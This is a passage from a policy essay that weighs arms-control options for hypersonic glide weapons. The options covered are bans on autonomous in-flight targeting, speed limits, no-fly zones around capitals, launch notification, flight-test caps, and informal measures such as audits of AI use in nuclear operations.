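| No choosing of new targets in flight | Unintended strikes on nuclear weapons; fear for mobile launchers | Hardly, except through limits on sensors | States that want to hit moving launchers or ships |
| Speed limit for conventional gliders | Mistaking a glider for an attack on the leadership | In tests, yes | States that want very long-range conventional gliders |
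| No-fly zones around capitals | The same mistake | Only as a glider approaches | Planners whose targets are near capitals |
| Separate nuclear and conventional types | Warhead ambiguity | Yes, with inspections | China, Russia and North Korea |
| Launch notification | Misreading a launch | The launch, but not the warhead or target | Attackers who need surprise |
| Flight-test limits | First-strike pressure and arms racing | Mostly | States still developing gliders |

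**Choosing new targets in flight.** A ban would have to distinguish between a person who sends new coordinates and a program that picks a target. If it covered both, nobody could divert a glider after learning that its target was a nuclear launcher. A ban on only target selection by software would address the danger more precisely, but it is the hardest of the six proposals to verify.

Su and colleagues propose a related ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. They would extend it to every weapon that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so that states could not evade it by calling a missile conventional. They believe no such system is in operation yet, so states would give up little by accepting the ban now. If the ban defined "autonomous" as steering without human help, it would cover nearly every nuclear missile in service, and no nuclear-armed state would sign it.

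**Speed limits.** Sanchez proposed that countries not use gliders faster than Mach 15 in conventional wars. Satellites and radars can measure a glider's speed in a test, so other countries would know if someone had developed a faster one. The limit would require countries to give up little today, because gliders need such speeds only for very long ranges and no country has announced a conventional glider with intercontinental range. But the limit works only if the defender believes the warhead is conventional. Russia's nuclear Avangard would be exempt, and a defender who detected a very fast glider would have even more reason to assume it was nuclear.

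**No-fly zones.** Sanchez also suggested keeping hypersonic weapons away from opponents' capitals, but the zones would have to be large. At 3 kilometres per second, giving leaders two minutes' notice would require a radius of 360 kilometres. A zone that size around Washington would also protect the naval base at Norfolk. Five minutes' notice would require a radius of 900 kilometres, and a zone that large around Moscow would include Kyiv. Military planners would object to any zone that sheltered important targets, and the protected country would be tempted to move more of them there.

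An exclusion zone could be written into guidance software fairly easily, as an area the glider may not enter even if the program would otherwise route it through. However, the opponent could not inspect that rule and would discover a violation only when a glider entered the zone. A promise to keep gliders out would still be useful to a government that wanted to keep a war limited, because each glider that stayed outside the zone would make the next one less alarming to the opponent.

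In *Technology Acquisition and Arms Control*, Lee argues that even a simple agreement to reject missiles with interchangeable warheads, and to verify what each type carries, would significantly reduce warhead ambiguity. The tools for verification exist, since inspectors could use radiation detectors under New START to confirm that an object was not nuclear. But Lee thinks Russia and China have little incentive to agree while they worry about American missile defences, and the plans for Golden Dome have added to that worry. China would also have to give up the flexibility of missiles such as the DF-26. Separating nuclear from conventional missiles would not reassure a country that feared losing its silos to accurate conventional gliders.

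**Launch notification.** In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of launches of intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles. A wider agreement could add China and cover shorter-range gliders. Satellites would reveal most unannounced launches, but they could not confirm that a warhead was conventional. Notification therefore works best for tests and for strikes on a third country, as when Russia warned the United States about the Oreshnik. In Lee's example of an American strike in Pakistan, a message to India and China could prevent a dangerous mistake. If software could change the glider's route, the message should list areas the glider will not enter rather than a planned path.

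**Flight-test limits.** Lee expects cheating on hypersonic limits to be easy to detect, because the weapons need special materials, test sites and repeated flights. A cap on tests would also keep commanders less sure that a learned program could find mobile launchers, which might make them less willing to try. But engineers could continue developing the program in simulators and on slow aircraft, where nobody could tell weapons work from ordinary research. A country that fielded the weapon anyway would have had fewer chances to find its faults. A limit on tests against moving targets would be more specific, but outsiders might not know that a target had moved. South Korea, which has just begun testing gliders, would probably see any cap as a way for the leading countries to keep their advantage.

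### Numbers, defences and smaller steps

Lee doubts that limits on numbers would achieve much, because hypersonic missiles are too expensive for countries to buy many and a few are enough to open a path through an opponent's air defences. She would instead restrict short-range weapons, which she considers destabilising, and leave long-range ones unrestricted. Her argument against limits on numbers makes sense for regional wars, but numbers matter a great deal for a strike on American silos.

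Lee also suggests a new treaty limiting missile defences, which would mean abandoning much of Golden Dome. The treaty would need 67 votes in the US Senate, and Lee had judged in 2022 that political division there would almost certainly impede any formal arms control treaty.

Less formal steps would avoid that vote. Kimball wants military officials to report regularly on how they use AI in nuclear operations, with independent audits, and proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would stop software from taking steps towards nuclear use. Su and colleagues point to the 1972 agreement in which the Americans and Soviets set rules for how their ships and aircraft behaved when they met at sea, without limiting the weapons themselves. A similar agreement for gliders could include advance notice and areas to avoid, and each side could judge the other's compliance by watching where the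 gliders flew.
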